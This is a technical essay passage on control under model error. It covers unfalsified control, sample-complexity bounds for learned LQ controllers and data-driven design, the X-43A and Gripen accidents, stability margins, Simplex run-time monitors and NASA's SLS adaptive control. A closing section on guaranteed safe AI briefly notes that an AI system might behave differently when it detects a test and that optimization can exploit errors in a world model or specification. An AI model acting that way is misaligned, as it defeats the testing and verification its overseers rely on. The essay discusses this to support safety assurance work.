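In 1997, Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao proposed testing controllers directly against data, without a model of the plant. In their method, unfalsified control, recorded inputs u and outputs y falsify a controller if they show that it would have violated the specification, even if a different controller was in the loop during the recording. Jun and Safonov describe the calculation in *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method*. For each candidate controller, the engineer computes a fictitious reference signal, the command that would have produced exactly the recorded data if that candidate had been in the loop. For proportional feedback with gain k, this signal is r̃ = y + u/k.

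For example, suppose the plant of Rohrs and colleagues runs safely at k = 5, and the record contains an input of amplitude 1 at 16.1 rad/s. The output at that frequency is −0.0587 times the input. For the candidate k = 20, the fictitious reference is −0.0587 + 0.05 = −0.0087 times the input, so the output would have been 6.7 times as large as the command. If the specification allows a factor of at most 2, the record rules out k = 20 and every other gain from about 11.4 to well above 20, without anyone trying them. A record with only slow signals would not rule out k = 20.

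Jun and Safonov state that the method supports no claims about the plant's future behaviour, such as stability. Kosut similarly says the only guarantee for a surviving controller is that the data have failed to prove it inconsistent. The engineer uses prior knowledge to choose the candidate controllers and the specification. No controller may survive if the set is small, but a large set takes a lot of computation. Jun and Safonov therefore replace the set with a single gain that a rule adjusts whenever the data violate the specification.

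In the simulations, the gain the rule reached depended heavily on the specification. For the plant 1/(s² + 2s), a limit on the accumulated squared error led to a gain of about 177, while a limit on the momentary error led to 2.77. For a gain k, the value calculated under the first specification is the accumulated square of the input divided by 2k², so a higher gain looks better on any given record. The simulated plant is stable at every positive gain, but with an additional lag of 0.02 seconds it would become unstable above k = 104. The rule can only raise the gain, so if the loop started to oscillate, the rule would make the instability worse.

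## Learning a controller from data with finite-sample guarantees

Unfalsified control assumes almost nothing about the plant and so cannot promise stability. Statistical learning theory makes strong assumptions and gets strong promises in return. Its standard problem is a plant that obeys

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

with n states, p inputs and independent Gaussian noise w. The engineer measures the full state but doesn't know A and B. The goal is the discrete-time version of LQ control, a low long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The theory aims to state, after N experiments, how far the learned controller's cost is above the optimum and how likely the loop is to be stable.

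### From experiments to an error bound

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) splits learning a controller into three steps: fit a model, bound its error, and design a controller that tolerates that error. Each experiment starts at x = 0 and applies random Gaussian inputs. Least squares then gives the estimates Â and B̂ that minimize the sum of ‖x⁺ − Âx − B̂u‖² over the recorded steps.

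Successive states depend on each other, which complicates the statistics, so their theorem uses only the last step of each experiment. If N is at least 8(n + p) + 16 ln(4/δ), then with probability 1 − δ

‖Â − A‖ ≤ (16σ_w/√λ) · √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ)/N),
‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ (16σ_w/σ_u) · √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ)/N).

Here σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the test inputs, and λ is the variance of the final state in the direction where it varies least. Quadrupling the number of experiments halves the bound. A and B have n(n + p) unknown entries, but the number of experiments needed grows only in proportion to n + 2p, because each experiment yields n numbers.

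For the three-state, three-input system that Dean and colleagues simulate, the constants in their first bound are so large that guaranteeing B̂ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million experiments. A second theorem, which uses the recorded data in its bound, reduces this to roughly 5,000. They design their controllers using bootstrap error estimates instead of either bound. They simulate the fitted model with fresh noise, refit it, repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences from the original fit. In their tests, this estimate was typically about twice the true error. But the bootstrap draws its data from the fitted linear model, so it can't detect a nonlinearity or a missing state.

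### Robust design with system-level synthesis

Finding the exact worst-case cost over all errors within the bounds is a μ problem with real coefficients, which is computationally hard. Dean and colleagues accept some conservatism to avoid it. Under any linear controller, the state and input are weighted sums of past disturbances, with weights Φ_x(k) and Φ_u(k) for a disturbance k steps back. System-level synthesis searches over these weights instead of the gain K. Some controller produces a given stable set of weights exactly when Φ_x(1) = I and

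Φ_x(k+1) = AΦ_x(k) + BΦ_u(k).

This condition is linear in the unknown weights, which keeps the search convex.

The designer knows only the estimates Â and B̂, so the weights satisfy the condition for the true plant up to a mismatch, (Â − A)Φ_x + (B̂ − B)Φ_u. By the small-gain theorem, the true loop is stable if the H-infinity norm of this mismatch is below 1. The error bounds ε_A and ε_B give an upper limit γ on this norm. The square root of the average cost on the true plant is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times its value on the estimated model, and the design minimizes this bound. If no γ below 1 is achievable, the software reports that the problem has no solution, a sign that the model is too uncertain.

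With J* for the optimum and K* for the optimal gain, the loss satisfies

(J − J*)/J* ≤ 5(ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)M,

provided the right side is at most 1. M is the H-infinity norm from the disturbance to the state in the optimal loop. Together with the error bound, this makes the relative loss shrink in proportion to √((n + p)/N).

### Certainty equivalence and when to prefer it

The alternative, certainty equivalence, skips the robust step. We can compare the two approaches on a one-state version of the simulated system, x⁺ = 1.01x + u + w, with Q = 0.001 and R = 1. The optimal controller is u = −0.042x. In this comparison, the engineer knows the coefficient of u but has to estimate the 1.01, and sets the error bound to the true size of the error. The robust design in the table uses a fixed gain.

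| Estimate of 1.01 | Extra cost, certainty equivalence | Extra cost, robust design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | unstable | 19% |
| 1.00 | 7% | 2% |
| 1.02 | 5% | 29% |
| 1.07 | 95% | 334% |

An estimate of 0.95 makes the plant look stable without control, and because the objective penalizes control heavily, the certainty-equivalent gain is only 0.009. The real plant needs a gain above 0.01 to be stable. The robust design never goes unstable, but it always raises the gain, which increases the loss if the estimate was already too high. The theorem on its loss applies here only if the estimation error is below about 0.0065, but the design stays stable under much larger errors.

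In the full simulation, three such states are weakly coupled. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of 100 repetitions, with no sign in the calculation that it would fail in the rest. When it did stabilize the system, it often did better than the robust controllers. A design that minimized the estimated model's cost and used the small-gain condition only to ensure stability did nearly ten times better than the one that minimized the worst-case bound.

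Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) explain why in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. They prove that once the estimation error ε is small enough, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is proportional only to ε², whereas the bound for the robust design is proportional to ε. Since ε shrinks as 1/√N, the extra cost shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. In the one-state example, halving the error from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the extra cost from 7% to under 2%. But ε has to be much smaller than the robust design requires before certainty equivalence is guaranteed to stabilize the plant. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

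An engineer can also use Dean and colleagues' small-gain condition to check a certainty-equivalent gain. In the table, the gain passes for every estimate except 0.95. A reasonable procedure is to compute the certainty-equivalent gain first and turn to robust design if it fails the check.

The constants in the published bounds are too loose to settle the choice. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives one of the cleaner bounds, in which the extra cost is at most 142‖P‖⁸ times the sum of squared errors in the coefficients, where P solves the Riccati equation. For the one-state plant with Q = R = 1, this bound is about 7,200ε², while the true loss from an error ε in the coefficient 1.01 is about 2.1ε².

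### Learning during operation

So far the experiments end before the controller goes into service. A controller that learns in service pays for its mistakes, and theorists measure this by regret, the total cost over T steps minus T times the optimal average cost. Such a controller has to add noise to its own inputs, for a reason that a small example makes clear. Under the rule u = −x/2, the plants x⁺ = x + u + w and x⁺ = 1.5x + 2u + w both become x⁺ = x/2 + w. No amount of data collected under this rule tells them apart, although their optimal controllers differ. (This is the same lack of excitation that let the gains drift in the Rohrs simulations.)

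If the added noise has variance s², it costs about s²T in total and leaves an estimation error of about 1/(s√T). With certainty equivalence, the loss per step is the square of that error, so the total regret is roughly

s²T + 1/s²,

which is smallest at s² = 1/√T and then grows as √T. With the robust design's linear loss, the second term is √T/s and the best total grows as T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000.

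Simchowitz and Foster prove that the optimal regret grows as √(p²nT), up to logarithmic factors, which rules out the logarithmic growth in T that some researchers had conjectured was possible. Certainty equivalence with added noise attains the optimal rate if the controller keeps refining its estimates.

A regret bound limits the total excess cost, so the cost can still be very high for a while. Many of these algorithms also need a stabilizing controller to start from. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) proves a √T bound for a version with safety constraints, but its algorithm begins with a warm-up phase in which the cost may be high at each step.

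### Systems that need exponentially many samples

Results of this kind usually say that the data needed grow polynomially with the number of states, multiplied by constants that depend on the system. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, prove that those constants can themselves grow exponentially. Consider a chain of states in which the input reaches only the last one:

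x₁⁺ = x₁ ± μx₂ + w, x₂⁺ = μx₃, …, x_n⁺ = μu, with μ between 0 and 1.

Without control, x₁ drifts away from zero. The controller can stop it only through x₂, and the right direction to push x₂ depends on the unknown sign in the first equation. The input's effect shrinks by a factor of μ at every link, so noise almost completely hides its effect on x₁.

For any learning method, the number of samples N times the average input energy must be at least

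½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and κ is the controllability index, the number of steps the inputs need to influence every state. In the chain, κ = n. With μ = ½, unit input energy and δ = 5%, the minimum is about 15 samples for three states, 250,000 for ten and 260 billion for twenty.

The bound covers a whole class of systems, so it assumes an engineer who knows nothing that would distinguish one member from another. An engineer who knows from physics that a valve opens in the right direction knows the sign, which removes the difficulty in this example. The construction also relies on noise that enters only one state, and Tsiamis and colleagues leave open whether similar cases exist when noise excites every state. Their lower bound on regret does not need this restriction. It contains the factor 2^((κ−1)/2) and comes from a chain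 of integrators, in which each state accumulates the one below it. Small exploratory inputs to this chain grow into large movements, which add to the regret.

They also prove that the growth is at most exponential in κ, provided the couplings between states stay above a known minimum. A large system can still be easy to learn if the inputs reach every state within a few steps.

### Designing from data without a model

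Direct data-driven control does not compute the estimates Â and B̂. According to the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), most of the recent success in this area is based on or inspired by a 2005 result by Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor, now called the fundamental lemma. The engineer records one run of a controllable linear plant with n states and cuts it into overlapping windows of t steps. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + t, the possible t-step records of inputs and outputs are exactly the weighted sums of these windows. Persistently exciting of order n + t means that the matrix whose columns are the input's windows of length n + t has linearly independent rows.

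Take a plant that obeys x⁺ = 2x + u, although the engineer doesn't know the coefficients. Two recorded steps are

u = 1, x = 1, x⁺ = 3 and u = −1, x = 3, x⁺ = 5.

Weighting them by −5/4 and 3/4 and adding gives u = −2, x = 1, x⁺ = 0. So the controller u = −2x brings the state to zero in one step, and the engineer has found it without computing either of the system's coefficients.

De Persis and Tesi's *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) gives a general method for computing stabilizing controllers from data. It replaces A and B in the Lyapunov stability condition with matrices of recorded data, which yields a linear matrix inequality whose solutions give exactly the gains K for which u = Kx stabilizes the system. On a model of an unstable chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, 15 samples were enough, and the LQ gain computed from the data matched the one computed from the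 true model to about seven decimal places.

That accuracy depends on noise-free data, which determine A and B exactly anyway. With noise in the measured state, they prove stability if

γ < α²/(4 + 2α),

where γ measures the noise relative to the data and α comes out of the matrix inequality. Checking this requires a prior bound on the noise and on the size of A, or on the noise alone for a stricter version. In the reactor example with noise of up to 0.01, α was about 0.0001 and γ about 0.01, so γ was some four million times too large. The controller stabilized the plant regardless. In their simulations, the condition held only for noise of order 0.0001, while the method worked consistently at 0.01 and in more than half of cases at 0.1. An engineer who insisted on the guarantee would reject many designs that work.

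### Plants outside the assumed class

Every guarantee in this section assumes a linear plant, in most cases with a measured state that leaves nothing out. The plant of Rohrs and colleagues violates this assumption. Suppose an engineer samples it every 0.1 seconds, applies independent random inputs as Dean and colleagues prescribe, and takes the output y to be the whole state. With unlimited data, least squares converges to

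y⁺ = 0.970y + 0.037u.

As more data are collected, the statistical error bounds shrink to zero even though the model is wrong, so the robust design approaches the certainty-equivalent one. With weights Q = 420 and R = 1, as in the earlier LQ example, the certainty-equivalent gain is 13.5. At this sampling rate the real loop is unstable at gains above 7.5, and at 13.5 the amplitude of the oscillation doubles about every 0.4 seconds.

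The test inputs determine which wrong model the engineer gets. Lee and colleagues note that identification converges to the model in the chosen family that best explains the data under the inputs used in the experiment. If the same engineer uses only slow inputs, the fit approaches y⁺ = 0.915y + 0.169u, the same weights give a gain of about 5.0, and the real loop is stable.

In this case, a routine check of the random-input model's errors against past inputs would expose the mistake. About 80% of the remaining error comes from the input one step earlier, and independent noise could not produce that pattern. The finite-sample theorems don't include this check and instead assume the errors would pass it. The check would also miss a slow mode hidden beneath the noise, like the one in the previous section.

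For nonlinear plants, engineers commonly treat the difference from a linear model as noise, as De Persis and Tesi suggest for experiments that stay close to a resting point. Suppose the plant in the weighting example is really x⁺ = 2x + u + 0.1x³. If the engineer again starts at x = 1 and applies u = 1 and then u = −1, the method gives u = −7.9x, which makes the resting point unstable. If the starting state and inputs are ten times smaller, it gives u = −2.02x, and the state returns to zero from anywhere within about 3.2 of it. The engineer needs some idea of how strong the nonlinearity is to choose a small enough experiment.

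Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed this limit. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) notes that treating the nonlinear remainder as noise yields only local guarantees, and calls direct data-driven control of nonlinear systems an open problem. It also discusses the Koopman approach, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear one in a larger set of variables. The guarantees then depend on how well a finite set of variables captures the system, so model error remains a problem. *Data-driven predictive control of nonlinear systems using weighted regularization* (2026) applies recorded data to nonlinear plants, but stresses that the fundamental lemma holds only for noise-free, controllable linear systems. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) aims for stability with noisy outputs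 and input limits, but assumes a linear plant that doesn't change over time.

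## When the assumed error bound is wrong

On 2 June 2001, a NASA rocket carrying the X-43A, an uncrewed aircraft built to test an engine for speeds above Mach 5, broke up less than 15 seconds after a B-52 bomber dropped it. The rocket's control system had met its stability requirements in the engineers' analysis. But according to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), their models were wrong and made the stability margins look much larger than they were.

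### The X-43A launch vehicle

The launch vehicle was a modified first stage of Pegasus, a commercial rocket that is also launched from an aircraft and steers with fins. A normal Pegasus passes the speed of sound at about 40,000 feet. The X-43A's launch vehicle did so at about 22,000 feet, because the B-52 could not carry the full weight on the usual trajectory. The denser air raised the dynamic pressure, which determines the force on the fins, from 300 to about 650 pounds per square foot. With the same autopilot gains, that alone would raise the loop gain by a factor of about 2.2, or 6.7 decibels (dB). Designers can lower the gains to compensate, but they need an accurate model of the fins to know by how much.

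The motor fired 5 seconds after release. At 11.5 seconds the vehicle began to roll back and forth 2.5 times a second, and each swing was larger than the last. At 13 seconds the rudder's electric actuator stalled because the larger fin movements had produced higher air loads than predicted. The vehicle then slewed sideways and a fin broke off.

Afterwards the board corrected the models and recalculated the gain margin of the roll loop:

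| Roll loop | Gain margin | Tolerated increase in gain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 6 dB | 2.0 times |
| Prediction before the flight | 8 dB | 2.5 times |
| Corrected models, nominal values | under 2 dB | under 1.26 times |

The corrections removed more than 6 dB, so a design that had barely met the requirement would have been unstable even at nominal values. The actual design was still stable in this calculation, and the board could reproduce the accident only by also varying the models' coefficients within their uncertainty.

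The errors came from several places. Engineers had underestimated how much the fin actuators flexed under load and had modelled some of the actuators' electronic and mechanical parts incorrectly. They had made a mistake in transferring wind-tunnel data to the aerodynamic model, and had misread other results because they had too few measurements. They had also left out of the model how the heat protection changed the vehicle's outer shape. In the preflight analysis, they had varied the coefficients too little, so the uncertainty set was too small.

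The board examined 613 possible faults and found eleven that had contributed directly. NASA (2003) stressed that no single factor caused the accident. Correcting any one error alone would have made the vehicle stable. Calculating μ accounts for such combinations only if the engineer includes every error and gives each a realistic size.

There had been a warning in March 1999, when a Pegasus carrying a satellite called WIRE rolled, yawed and pitched far from its intended attitude near the speed of sound before recovering and reaching orbit. Engineers changed the autopilot and improved the models of the aerodynamics and the fins, and the next Pegasus flights succeeded. But those flights took place in thinner air, so they provided little evidence that the models were accurate at twice the dynamic pressure. Mechanical tests of the fin actuators and wind-tunnel tests of a small model finally exposed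 the errors, and NASA could have done both before the launch.

Other rockets have failed in similar ways. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists the first Pegasus XL, which failed in 1994 because of poor aerodynamic modelling, and a Conestoga rocket, which failed in 1995. Conestoga's engineers had the wrong frequency for one of the rocket's bending modes and had not vibration-tested the complete vehicle. The control system kept exciting the bending until the steering ran out of hydraulic fluid.

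### The Gripen and its pilots

The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen is an unstable fighter that cannot fly without its flight computer. The same pilot survived two Gripen crashes, one on landing in February 1989 and the other during an air show over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. In *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigators, Statens haverikommission, attribute both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

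In 1993 the pilot was rolling out of a slow, steep turn. He was already holding the stick 2° to the right because an automatic trim function had switched itself off, so a movement about as large as those he had made in practice took the stick to its stop. The aircraft rolled much faster than he expected. His corrections made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, which delayed the aircraft's response, and he corrected again. Within about 2.5 seconds the pitching had grown so large that the aircraft stalled, too low to recover.

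The developers already knew that a pilot could stall the aircraft with large stick movements. They considered the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would steer that way, and they left the behaviour out of the pilots' manual. Statens haverikommission found that judgement reasonable in itself, but wrote that the known effects of rate limits should have led to a deeper analysis.

The assumption about pilots was an error bound too, since a pilot is part of the control loop. Saab had data that cast doubt on it. When three test pilots landed in similar turbulence, their average stick activity was 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator but 14, 24 and 11 in flight. Saab had also studied rate limits thoroughly for landing, but not sufficiently for the rest of the permitted flight conditions, where the second crash happened.

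Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, write that an unstable fighter like the Gripen typically has a phase margin of 45°, and that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces it. By the formula from the section on the X-15 crash, a sine-wave command that requires 2.2 times the maximum speed comes out 45° late, which is the entire margin. The output also shrinks by about 30%, and an unstable aircraft can tolerate only a small loss of gain. According to FlightGlobal, later software added 11 filters that limit the effect of stick movements as the control surfaces approach their maximum speed.

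### Required margins

Certification rules require a stability margin even when the analysis shows a stable loop. The American military specification MIL-F-9490D of 1975 requires 6 dB of gain margin and 45° of phase margin over most of the operating range. Above the frequency where the structure starts to bend, it requires 8 dB and 60°, which makes sense because models are usually less accurate there.

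The 6 dB and 45° margins seem to come from long experience with servo systems rather than from measurements of model error. In a standard second-order loop, 45° of phase margin gives a damping ratio of 0.42 and an overshoot of about 23%, so that figure is as much about an acceptable response as about safety. The reasons that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote for having margins, such as ageing and manufacturing tolerances, explain why a reserve is needed but not why the gain margin should be 6 dB, a factor of two. Authorities have also relaxed the figures when no design could meet them, as they did for the X-29.

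On the X-43A, the modeling error exceeded the required stability margin. A larger required margin might have saved the vehicle, but Bode's integral implies that every margin means giving up some performance, and nobody can say in advance how large a margin would be enough.

### Disk margins

A disk margin covers the simultaneous changes of gain and phase that the separate margins ignore. It multiplies the loop by a complex number f and finds the largest disk of values around 1 for which the loop stays stable. In the usual balanced version, its size is

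α = 2 / (peak of |S − T|),

and the guaranteed gain change runs from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α).

For the plant of Rohrs and colleagues with k = 5, |S − T| peaks at 3.19 near 10 rad/s, so α is 0.63. The loop tolerates any gain factor between 0.52 and 1.91, a phase change of up to 35°, or any combination inside the disk. Taken separately, the gain margin is 3.4 and the phase margin is 43°. The loop can tolerate a 44% gain increase or an extra delay of 0.05 seconds alone, but the two together bring it to the edge of instability.

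With several loops, the engineer can apply a different factor to each at the same time, which reveals weaknesses like that of the spinning satellite. But a disk margin is still computed from the model. For the nominal model 2/(s+1), it has its largest possible value, α = 2, at both k = 5 and k = 20, although the real loop is unstable at k = 20.

### Measuring margins in flight

Engineers can measure the loop transfer function L instead of calculating it from a model of the aircraft. They add a small test signal to the controller's output and record the signal before the point where they add it, c, and after it, u. Since c = −Lu, they can compute L as −c/u.

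Suppose the example loop runs safely at k = 1. A test at 16.1 rad/s would give L = −0.0587, so the loop would become unstable at a gain 17.0 times higher. The test would show a lag of 180° at this frequency, whereas the nominal model predicts 86°. One test at a safe gain would therefore refute the model and give the correct limit, but a test that used only slow signals would not.

The measured phase margin holds for one flight condition and for small signals. The Gripen's delays appeared only when large commands saturated the control surfaces, so a test with a small signal would have shown a normal phase margin.

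Flight-test teams therefore expand the flight envelope, the range of allowed speeds and altitudes, in steps. They begin where the models are most reliable, compare measurements with predictions, and correct the models before going further. If the loop gain is proportional to dynamic pressure, a 10% increase in dynamic pressure reduces the gain margin by about 0.8 dB. If the team measures a 2 dB reduction instead, it has found a model error while it still has margin left. This works if the margin shrinks gradually, but a sharp change near the speed of sound can fall between two test points.

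The X-43A's launch vehicle could not do this, because it flew once and passed through the critical speeds in a few seconds. In effect, its dynamic pressure went from 300 to 650 pounds per square foot in a single step.

Envelope expansion also has to cover how pilots fly. Statens haverikommission recommended more flights with tactical tasks, because simulators and prescribed test manoeuvres had not shown how pilots would use the Gripen's controls. Simulations after the crash showed that the aircraft could stall well inside its angle-of-attack limit.

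### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance prepares a response to things that may go wrong in operation. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the state and switches to a simpler, verified controller before the state leaves the region from which the simple controller can recover. The complex controller does not need to be verified, so it can be a neural network. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for aircraft based on this idea, and revised it in 2021.

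If a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 m/s, its simple controller might just brake. If the monitor assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a switching time of 0.2 seconds, it has to switch to the simple controller at least 12 metres from the wall. If the drone can only brake at 4 m/s², it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, even though the monitor and the switch worked as designed.

The monitor therefore needs its own error bound for the plant under the simple controller. The plant model is often easier to check than the complex controller, which is the main reason to use the method. The monitor also needs correct measurements, and the simple controller needs working actuators, so switching doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same faulty sensor or saturated actuator. It also doesn't help much if engineers designed both controllers with the same wrong model. For example, a backup autopilot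 for the X-43A based on the same fin and aerodynamic models might have oscillated too, unless its gain had been much lower.

Relying on a backup also assumes that the warning will come in time. The Gripen had a warning for rate saturation, with the pilot as the backup. To avoid false alarms, the developers had delayed all warnings by about a second, without analysing what the delay meant for each one. The warning appeared after the aircraft was out of control. On the X-43A, only 1.5 seconds passed between the start of the oscillation and the rudder's stall. A monitor that reacts faster will interrupt normal operation more often.

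### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for the Artemis Moon missions, takes a different approach. Its main controller is a conventional one with gains that follow a schedule, based on the design used for Saturn rockets. An adaptive part multiplies this controller's command by a factor k, which is normally 1. Leaving out its limits and simplifying a filter, k obeys

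(1/c) dk/dt = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1),

where c sets the speed and K_e and K_s are constants. The signal y_e measures how far the rocket's response lags behind a reference model, and raises k when the rocket is sluggish. The signal y_s measures activity in the steering command at frequencies where bending or sloshing fuel would show up, and lowers k. The last term pulls k back to 1. The idea for the second signal came from the adaptive controllers of the 1960s, including the one on the X-15.

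In the early SLS design, k could range only from 0.5 to 2, or 6 dB in each direction. If the main controller really has a 6 dB margin both ways, no constant value of k between these limits makes the loop unstable. A changing gain still can (see the section on integral quadratic constraints), so NASA also applied the circle criterion. A Lyapunov proof covers the error signal and the pull towards 1 for a modified version of the algorithm. VanZwieten and colleagues knew of no stability proof for the part that lowers the gain, and analysed it with an approximate frequency-domain method. In detailed simulations, the adaptive part added 5 dB of gain margin on average.

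The limits on k are safe only if the rocket has the 6 dB margin they assume. If the real margin were 2 dB, like the X-43A's, doubling the gain would destabilize the rocket, and the algorithm would have to detect the oscillation and lower the gain in time. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* reports that the SLS design met all its stability criteria with little excess margin.

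In 2013 NASA tested the algorithm on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow response. The aircraft flew 95 simulated launch trajectories, many with deliberately wrong conditions, and the algorithm also suppressed a structural vibration that the team had made unstable on purpose. The algorithm's first launch was the uncrewed Artemis I on 16 November 2022. During the ascent, k stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw while the two boosters burned out unevenly, when it stayed within the range predicted before the flight.

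Artemis I supports the claim that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal flight. Nothing went wrong, so the flight didn't test whether the adaptive part can save a rocket. The evidence for that ability comes from the F/A-18 and from simulation. The adaptive gain and other signals did show more roll activity than the simulations had, and engineers traced the difference to friction in the engines' steering bearings, which the preflight models had left out. Since 2012, NASA's safety engineers had also been building their own ascent models to check the programme's. After the flight, both groups compared their simulations with the recorded data, according to *Independent Verification and Validation for Artemis I Ascent Integrated Flight Performance Simulation*.

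### The safeguards on the example plant

The plant of Rohrs and colleagues shows which safeguards would detect a false error bound. If an engineer trusts the 10% bound from the section on H-infinity design and chooses k = 20, the control loop will be unstable on the real plant.

| Safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 6 dB and 45°, calculated on the nominal model | Passes, with infinite gain margin and 91° |
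| Disk margin, calculated on the nominal model | Passes, with the largest possible value |
| Raising k in steps on the real plant | At k = 5, S at 16.1 rad/s is 1.42 instead of the predicted 0.83 |
| Measuring L on the real plant at k = 1 | Gives the true limit of 17.0 |
| Monitor that switches to k = 5 | Recovers after the oscillation has started, if it switches in time |
| Adaptive factor between 0.5 and 2 | Can reduce the effective gain to 10, which is stable |

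Only the two kinds of test on the real plant detect the false bound before the loop becomes unstable. The calculated margins miss it because the engineer computes them from the incorrect model, though they would protect the loop against a modest error, such as a plant gain 50% higher than assumed. The adaptive factor tolerates a larger error, up to k = 34 in this example, and a record of k far from 1 would alert engineers afterwards. A monitor detects only the consequence of the error, and it depends on somebody having established that k = 5 is safe.

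Both tests work only if there are signals near 16 rad/s, and neither would reveal a rate-limited actuator like the X-15's if the signals were small.

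## Conservative world models in guaranteed safe AI

The engineers of the X-43A could draw on physics, wind tunnels and earlier flights, but they still got the error bound wrong. An AI system that writes software, moves money or gives medical advice acts in an environment that equations describe much less well. Some AI researchers nevertheless want to prove such systems safe with a world model that allows for more outcomes than will actually occur.

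*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of methods. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues the same idea. The paper argues that tests alone can't give the assurance that society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants, because testers may miss failures and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test.

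### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model takes a state of the world and an action by the AI system and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification gives each combination of AI system and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the guarantee holds if the result lies in a permitted range.

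One proposed example of guaranteed safe AI is an agent that designs DNA sequences. The specification limits the risk that a sequence could help produce a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. A sequence goes to the synthesis machine only if the verifier can show that the sequence's risk stays below a conservative bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from trained black-box simulators at level 1 to models proved consistent with the laws of physics at level 4. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10, with standard test suites at level 2, automated attacks on the system at levels 4 and 5, and strong guarantees starting at level 8. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people don't have to trust the system that found it.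 Similarly, a Lyapunov function is much easier to check than to find.

### Overapproximation and people

The definition requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to overapproximate them. An overapproximation contains everything the real system could do and possibly some things it could not. Robust control likewise requires the uncertainty set to contain the real plant. The words "if feasible" matter because a guarantee may be false if the model leaves out real behaviour.

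Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the behaviours a person might show without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for each one. A system can combine a precise model of its own sensors with a nondeterministic model of the people around it.

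The more behaviour a world model allows, the fewer actions can be proved safe. Suppose a self-driving car's world model allows every pedestrian to walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction at any moment. A pedestrian standing 1 metre from the car's path could be in it half a second later. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², it can be sure of stopping or getting past in time only at 5 m/s (18 km/h) or less, even ignoring its reaction time and length. To pass at 50 km/h, it would need a gap of about 2.8 metres. Human drivers routinely pass pedestrians more closely than that, because they assume that people on a pavement usually stay there.

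Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, report the same experience from robotics. Engineers who lacked good models of people used rigidly pessimistic ones, and the machines were often too cautious even in ordinary situations. They call for "appropriate pessimism" and treat how to achieve it as an open question.

### How the guarantee weakens with time

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the effect of model error with a formula. Suppose the verifier has proved that a system satisfies its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

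| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. To guarantee a 99% chance, the error rate per step, ε, must be at most about 0.00001. Both chances are lower limits, since many errors would be harmless.

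The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at the next step given that none has occurred so far. Suppose instead that the model will err exactly once in 1,000 steps, at a random step. The chance of an error at any particular step is 0.001, but the chance of finishing all 1,000 without an error is zero.

Testing could support a value of ε, but showing with 99.9% confidence that ε is at most 0.00001 takes about 690,000 independent steps without an error, by the sampling calculation from the section on the structured singular value. That result applies only under the test conditions, and a capable AI system may seek out others. If it searches 1,000 plans and the model wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one approved plan is unsafe. If breaking a rule improves a plan's score, the search will tend to select that plan. Dalrymple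 and colleagues discuss this effect for specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. The optimization tools in the X-29 example could exploit a model's errors in the same way.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but ten deployments of 100 steps involve as much exposure as one of 1,000. The total risk falls only if somebody uses the pauses to correct the world model.

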